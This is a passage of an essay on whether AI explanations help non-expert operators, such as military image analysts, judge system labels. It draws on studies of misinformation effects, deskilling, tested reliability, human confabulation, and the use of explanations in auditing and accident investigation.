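In the final test, people who had read incorrect explanations scored 9 points lower than those who had read correct ones, a difference of about half a building out of six. Spitzer and colleagues call this a "misinformation effect" and treat it as significant, but the p-value of 0.085 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The people who had read incorrect explanations still did better than in their first test, and they scored 12 points higher than people who had received no AI help. The incorrect explanations seem to have reduced how much people learned, though the name may give the impression that they ended up knowing less than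 before.

People probably learned mostly from the AI's answers. Those who saw only the answers scored 14 points higher in the final test than those who had no AI, perhaps because twelve correctly labelled buildings are useful examples even without explanations. Those who also saw correct explanations scored another 7 points higher, but this could be chance, because the reported statistical tests imply a standard error of about 5 points for such a difference.

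Participants also described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions. The average score was 54.6% after incorrect explanations and 62.4% after answers alone (p = 0.046). Since all the answers were right, participants had little reason to doubt the explanations. An operator could be misled in the same way if the system correctly labels a launcher but cites the ventilation cover on its roof as evidence. The operator would make the right decision but learn to look for the wrong sign, and might later mistake a supply lorry for a launcher.

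The final test came minutes after the task, so it can't show whether the learning lasted. Other research suggests that people may learn more if the AI doesn't give them the answer. Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina found in 2022 that people made better choices about food when they saw an AI's recommendation and explanation, but showed no sign of learning. People who saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer themselves did learn.

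People who lose AI help can also do worse than if they had never had it. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published an experiment with nearly a thousand school students in Turkey. An ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 raised marks on mathematics practice problems by 48%, but in an exam without AI, the same students scored 17% lower than those who had practised without a chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

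Experts may also lose skill. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that experienced doctors at four Polish centres found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of bowel examinations before they started using AI to find growths. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the examinations they did without AI. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the fall. If image analysts lost skill in the same way, fewer people could notice a system's errors, whatever explanations it gave.

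### Tested reliability instead of explanations

Operators might not need to judge each label if tests have already shown that the system is accurate enough. The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Relying on plausible explanations has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because a theory of cancer implied that this would prevent recurrence, until clinical trials proved the theory wrong. London would restrict each AI system to the specific tasks for which tests have established its accuracy. He argues that preferring a less accurate system because people can interpret it puts patients at risk.

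If an opaque system labels 95% of trucks correctly and a readable one labels 90% correctly, the readable system makes 50 more errors per 1,000 trucks. To offset this, operators would have to correct 50 more errors than they introduce by rejecting correct labels. The operator in the earlier example, who saw explanations, rejected twice as many correct labels as wrong ones, and so introduced more errors than they corrected. Rudin would reply that readable models are often just as accurate, in which case operators would have no extra errors to offset.

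In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. A heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing what the system found there, and doctors tend to assume that it found what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough testing instead, including on data from outside the institution that built the system.

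*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can improve users' working understanding of a system, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) also defend explanations against these criticisms in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. But both defences concern people with medical training, who can compare an explanation with what they know. A non-expert could use the same explanation to justify a decision without knowing whether the justification was sound.

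*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) argues that explanations of military AI mainly help the engineers who design the systems and find their faults, while the people who use a system in combat mostly need to predict what it will do. Wood compares these users to the handler of a combat dog, who can't know the dog's reasons but knows when it is likely to misbehave. He can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, including one that means the dog knows food is nearby and is trying to find it. He could explain to a stranger that this sniffing is faster and more frantic, but the stranger wouldn't know how fast the dog normally sniffs.

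Wood also worries that explanations could make close familiarity with a system seem unnecessary. Commanders might assume that anyone who has trained on one system can handle another, or treat the presence of explanations as a formality. People who don't know the system well would not know which explanations to doubt.

The comparison with dogs makes a good case for system knowledge, but Buddy's owner has had the same dog throughout and soon finds out whether there was any food. An officer may get a new version of the software every few months and never learn what was on the truck. Wood supports the argument with analogies rather than experiments, so it is unclear how much familiarity would help an officer under these conditions.

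### What tests can't cover

Wood accepts that developers can't train a system on every situation from every angle and in every kind of weather. London wants them to find the conditions in which it becomes inaccurate, but an enemy can create conditions that no tester thought of. Even a perfect test gives only an error rate, so an officer who knows that a system is right about 98 trucks in 100 doesn't know which two it gets wrong.

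An explanation concerns one case, so it could in principle reveal an error that tests missed. A non-expert would catch some of these errors. If snow confuses the system and the heat map highlights a snowdrift beside the truck, anyone can see that something is wrong. But if the enemy welds a dummy launch rail to an ordinary truck, the heat map will probably highlight the rail, just as it would on a real launcher. Only someone who knows what real rails look like has much chance of noticing the fake.

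Even obvious faults in an explanation may not alert users to an unreliable model. In the study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps that highlighted irrelevant areas did little to protect clinicians from biased models. Non-experts can't be expected to do better when an explanation's faults are harder to see.

Testing and explanations therefore miss some of the same errors when the operator is a non-expert. An army can reduce the harm by using the system only in conditions testers have covered, or by having an analyst look at the image before anyone acts on the label.

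### Human explanations are unreliable too

It may be unfair to expect more of AI systems than of people. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) describes experiments in which people gave false accounts of their own choices. In one, students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent, but none of them mentioned the words when they explained why. In another, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes secretly switched the photographs. Participants noticed only 25% of the switches, and the rest of the time they readily explained a choice they hadn't made.

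Kovite suggests that an AI system that can explain itself might give commanders a more accurate account of a decision than a soldier could. This is plausible for a simple, readable model, because its explanation is the calculation it used. It is less clear for language models, whose explanations often leave out a hint that changed their answer. Kovite notes that people recognise influences on their decisions when those influences are noticeable and seem relevant, so a fair comparison would have to give people and models equally obvious hints.

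One of Kovite's own examples shows that an explanation can be useful even if it isn't faithful. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov treated a warning of a US nuclear attack as a false alarm. He explained that the US would hardly attack with only five missiles, that the warning system was new, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He also mentioned a "funny feeling" in his gut, which Kovite thinks probably drove the decision more than his reasons did. Even if that guess is right, Petrov's reasons were sound, and another officer could have checked the radar without knowing what had really moved him.

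In the same way, an analyst who rejects the label because the object has a hinge may have recognised a crane before noticing the hinge. The reason still helps another analyst check the decision, but an untrained officer can't judge it any better than they could judge a reason from an AI system. Officers can accept an analyst's word because of the analyst's training and record, which are two kinds of evidence on Goldman's list.

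### Uses for explanations that survive the criticism

Developers can use explanations to find faults in a system before anyone relies on it. They can examine many cases, change the images to confirm a suspicion, and ask subject experts about anything odd. Wood considers this one of the main benefits of explanations, and Ghassemi seems to agree. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on one of her talks, explanations should be used to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases.

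A case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 shows why testing alone may not be enough. A neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the network to decide who needed treatment might have sent them home.

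London rightly replies that the network's prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision. But tests against hospital records would have confirmed the prediction without revealing the danger. To notice the danger, someone had to see what the network had learned about asthma and know how hospitals treat the condition.

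Explanations can also help investigators after an accident. Investigators have more time than the operator, and they can rerun the system with altered inputs and consult specialists. Wood expects explanations to make it quicker to find the cause of unwanted behaviour. This requires the developer to keep the version of the system and the data it used. The explanation that appeared on the screen is also worth saving, even if it was unfaithful, because it shows what the operator had read before deciding. Such records could show whether the person who approved the strike on the school in Minab saw a warning.

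An operator can also use an explanation to consult an expert. The operator can point to the highlighted shape and ask an analyst whether it is a launch rail. This takes less time than having the analyst examine the whole image, but it may lead the analyst towards the system's answer, as matching photographs did with the bird experts. It would be safer for the analyst to identify the truck before seeing the label and the highlighting.

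The operator only has to know that the explanation depends on something they can't judge, not whether it is right. People don't always notice this dependence. In a study by Xuan and colleagues, participants read too much into explanations of health risks.
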